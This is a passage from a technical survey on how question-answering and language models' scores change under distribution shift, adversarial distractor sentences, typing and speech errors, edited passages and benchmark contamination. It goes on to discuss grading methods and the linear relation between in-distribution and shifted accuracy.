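*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), the best-known test of this kind, ends a SQuAD passage with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. A program first changes the question's meaning by replacing some words with antonyms and some names and numbers with similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one and combines it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers remove any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

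Five workers edit each sentence separately, so a question can have up to five altered passages. In the worst-case version, AddSent, the researchers run the model on all of them and count only its worst answer. In AddOneSent, they pick one of the sentences at random and use it for every model.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, adding a distracting sentence to the passages. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on one version of the test, AddSent. On another, AddOneSent, the published scores average 46.6. In the four models they examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence. The models had learned to look for words that resemble the question and often missed the difference in meaning.

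People did much better, but their scores depend heavily on the version. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent, so the drops were 13.1 and 3.4 points. The worst-case version overstates human error because people make occasional slips whatever the text, and five attempts give them five chances to slip. Suppose that people answer any version of a question wrongly 5% of the time, independently of the added sentence. The chance of at least one wrong answer in five is

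$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

Scoring only the worst answer would raise the error rate from 5% to 23% even if the added sentences misled nobody. Only 27.3% of the human errors came from the added sentence, which fits this explanation. AddOneSent is therefore the fairer comparison, with a drop of 3.4 points for people and about 29 for the models.

Training on altered passages helped mostly on tests with the same kind of alteration. BiDAF's F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after training on similar examples. Jia and Liang then moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored only 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

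Distracting text continued to lower the scores of much stronger models for years. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points on questions that require combining several facts when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs.

### The same leaderboard models on both kinds of test

Miller and colleagues also ran their SQuAD leaderboard models on AddSent and AddOneSent, so synthetic perturbations and natural shift can be compared on the same models. Scores on the altered passages still rise with SQuAD scores, but individual models lie farther from the trend line than they do under natural shift.

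| Test | Slope, F1 | R², F1 | R², EM | Typical distance from the line, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.1 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 2.9 |
| AddOneSent | 1.48 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| AddSent | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 5.5 |

The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the slope *b*, the R² and the standard deviation *s* of the models' SQuAD scores:

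$$\text{typical distance} = b\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}}$$

The table assumes an *s* of 6 points for illustration. Another value would change all six distances in the same proportion.

In F1, the linear fit is looser on both altered tests, AddSent and AddOneSent, than on any of the natural ones. Part of the scatter on AddSent comes from fitting a straight line to a curved trend, but the probit scale raises its R² only to 0.82, compared with 0.94 on Amazon. In EM the difference almost disappears, with an R² of 0.80 on AddOneSent and 0.82 on Reddit. The claim that natural shift keeps models closer to a line is therefore well supported for F1 but only weakly for EM.

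The F1 figures can be used to estimate the risk of choosing the wrong model. Suppose two models are 3 points apart on SQuAD, and their distances from the line are independent and normally distributed. With the same *s* of 6, the model that leads on SQuAD would score lower than the other about 2% of the time on the New York Times, 16% on Amazon and 28% on AddSent. A builder who expects deliberately misleading text should therefore test models on such text rather than rely on SQuAD scores.

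The opposite mistake is to choose a model for product reviews by its AddSent score. Across Jia and Liang's 16 models, Kendall's tau between original F1 and AddSent F1 is only about 0.33, calculated from their published scores. The SEDT ensemble fell from second place to tenth, while the single version of Mnemonic Reader rose from seventh to first. Most of the models had similar original scores, which makes swaps more likely. Even so, choosing by AddSent would often have meant picking a different model than choosing by SQuAD, and the SQuAD ranking predicts the order on Amazon reviews well.

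AddSent could still predict accuracy on Amazon reviews better than SQuAD does if models that score above their SQuAD trend line on AddSent also do so on the reviews. If models' distances from the two trend lines are unrelated, the R² between AddSent and Amazon is the product of the two values in the table, 0.73 × 0.89, or about 0.65, well below the 0.89 for unaltered SQuAD. Miller and colleagues do not report whether the distances are related.

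### Altered images and new photographs

Taori and colleagues compared image classifiers' effective robustness to artificial changes with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set with new photographs. The artificial changes were either corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated snow, or tiny changes computed to make the classifier fail. Among classifiers with special robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness to the corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with effective robustness to the computed changes (−0.05).

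Correlations are hard to detect on ImageNetV2 because the classifiers lie so close to its trend line that there is little variation left to predict. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural test sets. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did, though training on them did not make classifiers substantially more robust to new datasets. Classifiers trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter training images, were a clear exception, scoring 11.2 points above the trend on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

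These results do not settle the question for text, because image noise and Jia and Liang's added sentences expose opposite weaknesses. A classifier that fails on a noisy photograph is too sensitive to detail that leaves the content unchanged. The added sentences mislead question-answering models because the models overlook a change of a word or two that alters the meaning. The image study still shows which comparison is needed, and the closest result for question answering is consistent with its findings. RXF and FreeLB, which train models to resist small changes in their input, brought no gain on the 15 datasets of the 350-model survey.

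### Typing and speech errors

An altered test may predict more if its alterations resemble what users do. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) added errors to 1,190 questions from SQuAD's development set, both by program and through people, and left the passages unchanged. For typing errors, the program replaced letters with neighbouring keys in about a quarter of the words, while three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed. For speech errors, a synthetic voice or a person read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them. For translation errors, the program translated the English questions into German and back, while the more realistic version started from German questions by professional translators.

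The table gives F1. On the unaltered questions, RoBERTa scored 84.4 and BERT 84.7.

| Source of errors | RoBERTa, program | RoBERTa, people | BERT, program | BERT, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 77.0 | 83.4 | 73.6 | 81.8 |
| Speech | 81.4 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 67.1 |
| Translation from German | 80.9 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 80.0 |

RoBERTa's score fell 7.4 points with typing errors generated by a program and 1.1 points with typing errors made by people. In the speech test, it fell 3.0 points with a synthetic voice and 10.8 points with human speakers. Much of the difference in each test comes from the number of errors. The program garbled 24% of the words in the typing test, while people garbled 7%. The speech recogniser got 17% of words wrong with the synthetic voice and 31% with human speakers. A program could be set to the right error rate, but someone would first have to collect real errors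 to measure it.

The order of the models was much more stable. RoBERTa and BERT were almost tied on the original questions, but RoBERTa was ahead on all six altered sets. Two older models, both versions of BiDAF, stayed in third and fourth place throughout. The artificial errors predicted the ranking under human errors better than the clean scores did, although the comparison covers only four models and the older two were far behind. Under the definition used for natural shift, even the retyped questions are altered test examples, because the researchers had people retype them to test the models. The result shows that artificial typing errors can predict how models rank under real ones, but these two kinds of error differ much less than Wikipedia and product reviews do.

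Recent language models still lose accuracy on altered text. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open-weight models when the researchers changed words or added context, while paraphrases by a language model did comparatively little harm. *perturber* (2026), which defines 68 text alterations for such tests, cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which one alteration reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. These reversals show that rankings depend on the form of the prompt, but they do not show which model would do better on a new source. Equal losses would not show this either, since *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that two alterations can change a model's output in similar ways while disrupting different parts of the model.

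### Edits from Wikipedia's revision history

Wikipedia's editors constantly rewrite the passages that SQuAD uses, for reasons unrelated to testing models. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) built a test from these edits in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* They downloaded the full revision history of each article in SQuAD's development set and compared every version with the one before it. When an edit modified a paragraph and both versions of the paragraph had more than 500 characters, they kept the pair. They then looked for the SQuAD passages among the earlier versions and replaced each match with its edited successor, choosing at random if there were several. The questions and reference answers stayed the same. A passage remained in the test only if all the reference answers to at least one of its questions still occurred in the new text.

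The study covers 42 models: 16 encoder-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa, four sizes of Flan-T5, and 22 large language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. For the language models, an answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. All losses are relative to the score on the unedited passages.

The losses were small on the full SQuAD sets. The encoder-only models lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on version 1.1, and between 0.4% and 1.5% on version 2.0. Flan-T5 and most of the language models tested on these sets did about as well, and a few scored slightly higher on the edited text. Falcon-7B had the largest loss, 5.4% on version 2.0.

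Wu and colleagues also built two smaller challenge sets from questions that at least one encoder-only model had answered correctly on one version of the passage and wrongly on the other. They used the number of failures to choose which version to call the original. On the 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1, GPT-4o fell from 93.2 to 85.9, a relative loss of 7.8%, and the other language models lost between 6% and 17%. These models were not used to choose the questions, so they share some weaknesses with the older encoder-only models. The challenge sets do not show how much a typical edit lowers scores, which the full sets measure much better.

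One of these questions asks which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the University of Chicago. The original passage names Jon Corzine. A Wikipedia editor later added nine other business figures to the list, including a former Goldman Sachs chief operating officer who had become CEO of another firm. The editor had unintentionally added much the same kind of distractor as Jia and Liang's program, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 changed their answers to him.

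The kind of edit made little difference. Copy-editing, added detail and vandalism were about equally common among passages that caused errors and passages that did not. It mattered more whether the edit changed the sentence containing the answer. For answerable questions, that sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where all the models stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of cases where a model began to fail. People could still answer the question in 86% of 210 sampled failures, so about one failure in seven may reflect a question damaged by the edit rather than a weakness of the model.

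Losses were larger on seven other datasets. Thirteen language models lost an average of 3.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA and 22.2% on DROP. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edits impair numerical reasoning. The loss on DROP may also reflect outdated reference answers. If an editor corrects the date of a battle, the number of years between two battles changes too, but the old number may still occur in the passage, in which case the researchers' filter would keep the question. Their human check covered only failures on SQuAD 2.0.

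The wording of these edits is natural, since editors wrote it for their readers, but the researchers paired it with old questions that were written without reference to the edited passage. The source is still Wikipedia, so the full sets are best seen as a mild natural shift within it, close to the new Wikipedia test of SQuADShifts. Accuracy losses are small on both. The challenge sets consist of natural text chosen to be hard, like the photographs selected because a classifier had misjudged them. Neither the full sets nor the challenge sets can substitute for tests on Reddit or Amazon text. Language models further complicate the comparison because the edited passage may differ from the version in their pretraining text.

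Wu and colleagues then retrained six encoder-only models with edited passages from SQuAD's training articles. On the version 2.0 challenge set, this raised F1 on the edited text by 1.5 to 4.5 points for all six. On the version 1.1 set, four models improved, but BERT-Large fell from 70.2 to 67.5 and RoBERTa-Large from 79.5 to 76.5. Training on 13 types of artificial change, including swapped letters, deleted words and synonyms, also improved results on the natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. The smallest model, DistilBERT, benefited most.

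This is the best evidence here that artificial changes can prepare a model for natural ones, but the test probably overstates the benefit. The challenge sets contain questions that the original models got wrong. A retrained model will make somewhat different mistakes, so it can score higher on these questions even if it is no more robust. The comparison was with the original models, so it does not separate this effect from a real improvement. The gain was also measured on edits within Wikipedia and may not extend to a different source.

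### Contrast sets and questions written to fool a model

The alterations described so far leave the right answer unchanged. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests models on small edits that usually change it. In one passage, a secret agent "armed with spy gadgets" must stop a villain. The edit gives the gadgets to the villain, which changes the answer to the question of who is armed with them. Experts wrote the edits by hand without checking them against a model. F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP and from 70.5 to 55.4 on Quoref, a dataset about what names and pronouns refer to. People also lost 6.8 points on Quoref, so part of that drop comes from harder questions. Gardner and colleagues warn that failure on a contrast set reveals a weakness, but success on a few edits does not prove that the model understands the text.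 A good score would be even weaker evidence about accuracy on a new source, because the edits deliberately keep the style and subject of the original dataset.

People can also write new questions to make a model fail. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether such questions make good training data. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups, which wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, BERT in one group and ELECTRA in the other, while the third wrote ordinary questions. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from the different groups.

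RoBERTa trained on adversarial questions, which BERT had answered incorrectly, scored 6 to 9 EM points higher on three older adversarial sets than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions. On 12 datasets from the MRQA shared task, however, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse. Workers were randomly assigned to write one kind of question or the other, so differences between them are an unlikely explanation. The adversarial questions required numerical reasoning more often, which may partly explain why models trained on them did worse on other datasets. Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing training examples, instead of using them alone, produced a similar pattern.

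## Newly written test questions for large language models

The models in the SQuADShifts study had learned question answering mainly from SQuAD, and none had seen the new questions. But large language models may have trained on the passages, the questions or both. If such a model scores 90 on an old test and 80 on a new one, the new source may be harder for any reader, or the model may cope badly with the change. The model may also have remembered some answers to the old test because its training data contained the questions or their source passages, a problem called contamination.

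*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests how many examples from 20 benchmarks each of four recent base models can reproduce. Base models have learned from text but have had no further training as assistants. The paper concludes that contamination had worsened sharply within a month. A model's training data may be contaminated even if the model reproduces none of the examples. In *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), some models answered programming questions in almost the same words as the accepted answers on the forum Stack Overflow. Their accuracy dropped substantially when the prompt told them to ignore what they already knew, although a model may not be able to follow that instruction reliably.

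### Separating memory, difficulty and shift

Three scores are needed to tell these causes apart. Let *A* be a model's score on old questions from the familiar source, *B* its score on new questions written by the same procedure from the same source, and *C* its score on new questions from another source. Then

$$A - C = (A - B) + (B - C)$$

If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, *A* − *B* is the benefit of having seen the old test. *B* − *C* is the effect of changing the source when the model has memorised neither test. For example, if the scores were 90, 84 and 80, memorisation would account for 6 of the 10 points lost and the new source for 4. If people also lost 3 points between the two new tests, the new source would be harder for everyone, and only the remaining 1 point of the model's loss would suggest a weakness in the model.

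Many studies have only some of these scores and add other comparisons:

| Comparison | What it helps to separate | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new questions from one source | Memory from ability | The new questions may be harder |
| New questions from two sources | Change of source from memory | One source may be harder for everyone |
| People and models on the same questions | Difficulty from a model's weakness | People may know the answer conventions better |
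| The same question with and without its passage | Reading from recall | The passage may itself trigger recall |
| Models trained before and after a test appeared | Contamination from difficulty | Newer models are usually stronger |

*LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on online discussions, compares Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News threads from early 2026, so both the date and the source change. On average, 18 models had no systematic advantage on the older threads, which suggests that memorization did not help much. But if the Stack Exchange threads were also harder, their difficulty could have cancelled out any benefit from memorization.

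Comparing models by date requires knowing when their training data end. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates this by finding when a model's accuracy drops on 1,713 questions about news events. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tests models on questions about annual reports. The questions' author had kept them off the web until publication, and the paper compares models with different training cut-offs in case the questions have leaked since.

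### Questions with and without the passage

The simplest way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to remove the passage. *RepLiQA* (2024) compares models' scores on TriviaQA with their scores on questions about documents they had not seen. All the models did much better on TriviaQA. Without the documents, their TriviaQA scores hardly fell, but they scored poorly on the new questions. TriviaQA was therefore measuring mostly what these models already knew, so a drop from TriviaQA to a new test is weak evidence of how well they read.

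A question about a recent event can be hard because the model lacks the fact. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), recall of single facts fell by 55 to 72 points when the facts concerned events after the models' training. These questions came without a passage, so the drop reflects missing knowledge. *OKBench* (2025) supplies the news article with each multiple-choice question, and models above roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters then reached near-maximum accuracy. People guessed only 10% of the answers correctly before reading the articles and got all of them right afterwards.

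A correct answer without the passage does not prove contamination. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), models without internet access correctly answered 3.5% to 21.5% of questions about recent news. The researchers inspected some of these answers and found that models sometimes worked them out from general knowledge.

### Passages that differ from the training text

A model's training data may include an earlier version of a passage even if the model has not memorized the answer to any question about it. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested whether this exposure helps a model answer correctly. They reused the Wikipedia revision histories from their study of natural edits, but this time measured how much each edited passage differed from the text that a model was trained on.

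Measuring the similarity between test passages and a model's training data requires that the data be public. The eight models were OLMo, two sizes of OLMo 2, OLMoE, AmberChat, TinyLlama and two sizes of Dolly, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. For each edited passage, the researchers found the Wikipedia text with the same article title in the model's training data. A separate program converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the passage's score was the highest similarity between them. The researchers then sorted the questions into ten bins by similarity and calculated the model's accuracy in each. The questions came from six datasets: SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, an adversarial version of SQuAD, BoolQ, HotpotQA and WikiWhy, which asks about causes and effects.

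Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. The steepest reported drop was for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on BoolQ, from 71.1% in the most similar bin to 12.5% in a bin with similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Across the OLMo models and all six datasets, the fitted lines had an average slope of about 66, so accuracy was about 6.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 decrease in passage similarity. The slope was much gentler on HotpotQA, at about 24. Comparable declines appeared with other measures of similarity, with base models and with prompts for step-by-step reasoning.

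Human accuracy did not fall consistently on the four datasets the researchers used to test people. The edited passages therefore still contained the information readers needed, and the edits probably did not make the questions harder for everyone.

Before calculating these results, Wu and colleagues asked each model every question without its passage and excluded those it answered correctly. This removes questions the model could answer from memory, but also those it guessed correctly, and random guessing gets about half of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions right. For the OLMo models, the exclusion removed 36% to 61% of BoolQ. Because the model got all the remaining questions wrong without the passage, it would score zero if it ignored the passage and repeated its answers. This explains how accuracy can fall to 12.5% on a test where random guessing should give 50%. A low score therefore partly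 reflects how often the model repeats its original answer after being given the passage.

The exclusion removed 52% to 56% of the questions in SQuAD 2.0, compared with 2% to 6% in version 1.1. This is probably because the prompt allowed "unanswerable" as a reply, which is sensible when there is no passage and is also the reference answer to about half of the version 2.0 questions.

The lowest bins may also be very small. An accuracy of 12.5% could come from one correct answer in eight, and with only eight questions the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 47%. Fitting a line through bin averages gives such a bin the same weight as one with many questions. The overall decline is convincing because it recurs across datasets and models, but its size is uncertain. If the average slope is right, an edit that reduces similarity by 0.02 lowers accuracy by little more than 1 point, which fits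 the small losses the researchers found for typical Wikipedia edits. The study also provides little evidence about the strongest current models, whose training data are not public.

### EpiQAL: articles from March 2026 and a second journal

*EPIQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both a change of date and a change of source. The EpiQAL benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread and affect populations. A language model wrote the questions from 500 articles in the journal *PLOS Neglected Tropical Diseases*, three other models checked the options, and a person reviewed the doubtful ones. The benchmark has three parts of about 480 questions each. Part A covers facts stated in the article, part B requires combining several findings, and part C requires identifying the article's conclusion without seeing its Discussion section.

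The researchers then repeated the procedure with 96 articles that the same journal published in March 2026. Thirteen of the 14 models tested were released before then, so the articles could not have been in their training data. The exception, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, replaced an earlier version that its maker had withdrawn. Finally, the researchers repeated the procedure with 82 articles from the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, which covers a wider range of topics, including chronic disease and the environment.

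The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model chose exactly the right options, averaged over the 14 models. The averages and the rank correlations for the second journal were calculated from the scores published in the paper, which does not report them itself. The rank correlation used is Spearman's, which compares the models' positions on two tests. Like Kendall's tau, it equals 1 when the order is identical, but it is usually somewhat higher than tau.

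| Part | Original articles | March 2026 articles | Second journal | Rank correlation, original and March 2026 | Rank correlation, original and second journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stated facts | 78.2 | 78.7 | 81.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| B, combined findings | 53.0 | 54.6 | 66.4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| C, conclusions | 50.1 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Average scores barely changed on the articles from March 2026. Wei and colleagues conclude from the rank correlations that memorised articles do not explain the results. The averages are better evidence for this, because memorisation could raise every model's score equally without changing the ranking. Changes for individual models ranged from a 9-point fall to a 12-point rise, but the margin of error is about 10 points for a part with fewer than 100 questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, which could have been trained on the new articles,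 gained 7.9 points on part B, but two models that could not have been trained on them gained more.

The researchers' control of question difficulty complicates the comparison on parts B and C. If a question was too easy for a group of four models, a program rewrote it, replacing names with descriptions, until it was harder or had been rewritten three times. If the models had remembered the older articles, the questions about those articles would have been easier for them, and the program would have rewritten more of those questions, hiding some of the benefit of memory. Part A had no such control, so its change of less than half a point is the clearest sign that having seen the articles gave little advantage. This result applies only to the articles, since the questions were new in both versions.

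Removing the article from part A lowered average accuracy from 78% to 12%, so the models needed to read it. On part B, GPT-5-mini scored 50.2% with the article and 47.7% without it, so part B hardly tests how well that model reads new articles.

Scores rose on the second journal, by about 13 points on part B, so natural shift does not always lower accuracy. Some models gained far more than others. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.8% to 72.2%, while GPT-4.1-nano slipped from 67.8% to 64.6% and fell from fourth place to eleventh. The second journal's test is about as small as the March 2026 one, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why its rank correlation on part B is so much lower. The change of journal probably mattered more than the change of date. But Wei and colleagues chose this journal for its topics rather than its date, so models may have read some of its articles. They also report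 no human scores on either new set, so it is unclear whether the second journal's questions are easier for people too.

### GSM1k and later tests of mathematics

The best-known attempt to match an old test closely is GSM1k, which was modelled on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the new problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to produce new ones with the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after further checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

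Zhang and colleagues then checked whether GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two older models trained only on text from before GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

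Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most versions of Phi and Mistral showed a gap, while the strongest models of the time showed little or none. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, with a rank correlation of 0.6, so memorization of GSM8K seems to explain part of the gap but not all of it. Even models with a gap could solve new problems. For example, Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

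*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap like this could also come from imperfect matching, or from models adapting to GSM8K's style without memorizing its problems. It proposes testing whether a classifier can distinguish the two sets using only incidental features; if it can, the matching was not good enough.

Leakage of GSM8K still shows up in small open models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests for it by adding other examples from the same dataset to the prompt. Such examples normally make the text of a new problem easier for a model to predict, so when they make it harder, the model may already have learned that text. The examples made prediction harder on 21% of GSM8K problems for Gemma-2-2B and 78% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, but on none of the problems in a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operations. The paper treats this difference as proof that the models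 had memorised the original text. However, examples with redefined operations also show a model how those operations work, so they could help for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

Annual competitions supply new problems that researchers don't have to commission. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and used contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. If contestants at a given rank scored 80% in 2025 and 84% in 2024, a model that scored 80% in 2025 should score about 84% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 edition, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition.

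With 30 problems, a single model's excess could be partly luck. A model that scores 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points if its four attempts at each problem are independent, and about 14 if they always succeed or fail together. The small excess on HMMT makes contamination the more likely explanation for the pattern across models. If developers used AIME 2024 scores to choose between versions of their models, the excess would also include adaptive overfitting, which the replication of SQuAD did not find. Some of the 2025 problems were not entirely new, since Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME problems and one HMMT problem online.

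Rewriting a test often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that most reworked tests of common sense produced much the same rankings as the originals. WinoWhat, a reworked version of WinoGrande, changed the ranking but did not predict performance on other tasks better than WinoGrande did.

### Unpublished physics problems

The strongest current models score very highly on some unseen questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly with web search and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46 correctly in both settings.

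Scores on the new problems measure ability, but measuring a shift would also require scores on older problems of the same kind and difficulty. For a model that scores 98% on the new problems, the observed drop could be at most 2 points, since no older score can exceed 100%, although with only 50 problems the margin of error reaches down to about 90%. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50, so its loss could be anything from zero to 46 points.

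New questions may also rest on familiar material. Contributors often changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers, so the method was already published even though the answer was new. Removing web search had only a small effect, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers cannot rule out that answers leaked. The researchers also initially marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the experts' reference solutions contained errors.

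### Grading free-form answers

Even when two tests are well matched, stricter grading on one of them distorts the measured shift. Exact match (EM) and F1 are meant for models that copy a short span, but a language model often answers in a sentence. If the reference answer is "gravity" and the model writes "Precipitation falls because of gravity", the answer is right, but EM is 0 and F1 is only 0.33, because precision is 1/5 and recall is 1.

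Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, compared language models with smaller fine-tuned models on SQuAD 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no training on the task, scored 59.6 F1, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 82.4. This is an old result about an old model, but it shows how such a gap arises. About half of the questions are unanswerable, and the two models' scores on these were 49.1 and 83.5. From these figures, one can calculate approximate scores for the answerable half:

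| Model | EM, answerable questions | F1, answerable questions | EM, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44 | 70 | 49 |
| RoBERTa | 76 | 81 | 83 |

Three quarters of the F1 gap comes from the unanswerable questions. On the answerable ones, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 is 26 points above its exact-match (EM) score, while RoBERTa's is 5 points above. GPT-4 Turbo therefore often found much of the answer but did not match the reference answer exactly. The best language model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored below RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 but beat all three fine-tuned models on three of five other datasets, even with the same string-based scoring.

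String matching can also put language models in the wrong order. On HotpotQA, Ho and colleagues measured an EM of 14.8 for Mistral 7B and 7.1 for the larger Mixtral 8x7B. When another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged the answers, the scores were 75.5 and 84.6. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.85 with those of people across four datasets, much higher than EM or F1. It was better at judging numbers than job titles, so a change in the kinds of answers could still affect its accuracy.

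Current studies score answers in several ways. A common one is to count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, as Wu and colleagues did for most of their datasets. This accepts full sentences, but it would also accept a copy of the whole passage. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of differently worded answers, but they show the model the right answer among the options. When *LongSocialBench* replaced the options with open answers on a subset of questions, accuracy fell by 7.6 points but the ranking of models stayed the same. Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into numerical answers so that a program could check them, but still found two problems with more than one acceptable convention. Balunovic and colleagues check answers with both a program and a language model, and inspect an answer by hand when the two disagree.

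Comparing accuracy between two sources requires the grader's errors to be similar on both. *ListQA* (2026), a test with lists as answers, checks for this by comparing a language model's grading with that of people. On 3,313 list items from three models, F1 scores based on the two sets of judgments had a correlation of 0.965 overall and at least 0.92 in each of eight subject categories. The automatic scores were slightly lower than the human-based ones for all three models.

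## Why scores on two distributions fall on a line, and predicting the loss without labels

A SQuAD score predicts a fine-tuned model's score on newspapers, forum posts and reviews fairly closely, even where the loss is large. Nothing in the definition of a distribution shift requires this. Classical theory guarantees only that a model *f* cannot change its accuracy by more than some distance *d* between the two distributions:

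$$|\text{acc}_{D}(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

If the distance between the two distributions is 0.2, two models that both score 90% on the familiar test could score 70% and 100% on the new one. In practice, their new scores are usually close. If researchers knew why, they could say when scores on a familiar benchmark are a reliable guide to scores on other sources. They could also try to estimate the line without reference answers, which are the expensive part of a new test set.

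In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the linear pattern holds by evaluating more than 3,000 models, all on images. The table gives the fit on the probit scale for some of the distribution shifts they studied.

| Familiar test | New test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another collection | 0.991 |
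| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise added | 0.44 |

Longer training, more training images and different settings moved a model along the line rather than off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copy the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as neural networks.

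Scores did not fall on a line for Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. Models that scored 95% on images from the hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. A close linear fit is common, but it has to be checked for each shift.

### A Gaussian model of the line

*Accuracy on the Line* includes a simple mathematical model in which such a line must appear. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of *d* numerical features, *x*. The features of each class scatter around a centre, *μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other, with the same standard deviation *σ* in every direction:

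$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

Here *z* is standard normal noise. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. If *θ* is the list of weights, the answer is right when *y* and *θ*ᵀ*x* have the same sign, which means that their product is positive. Since *y*² = 1, that product is

$$y\,\theta^\top x = \theta^\top\mu + \sigma\, y\,\theta^\top z$$

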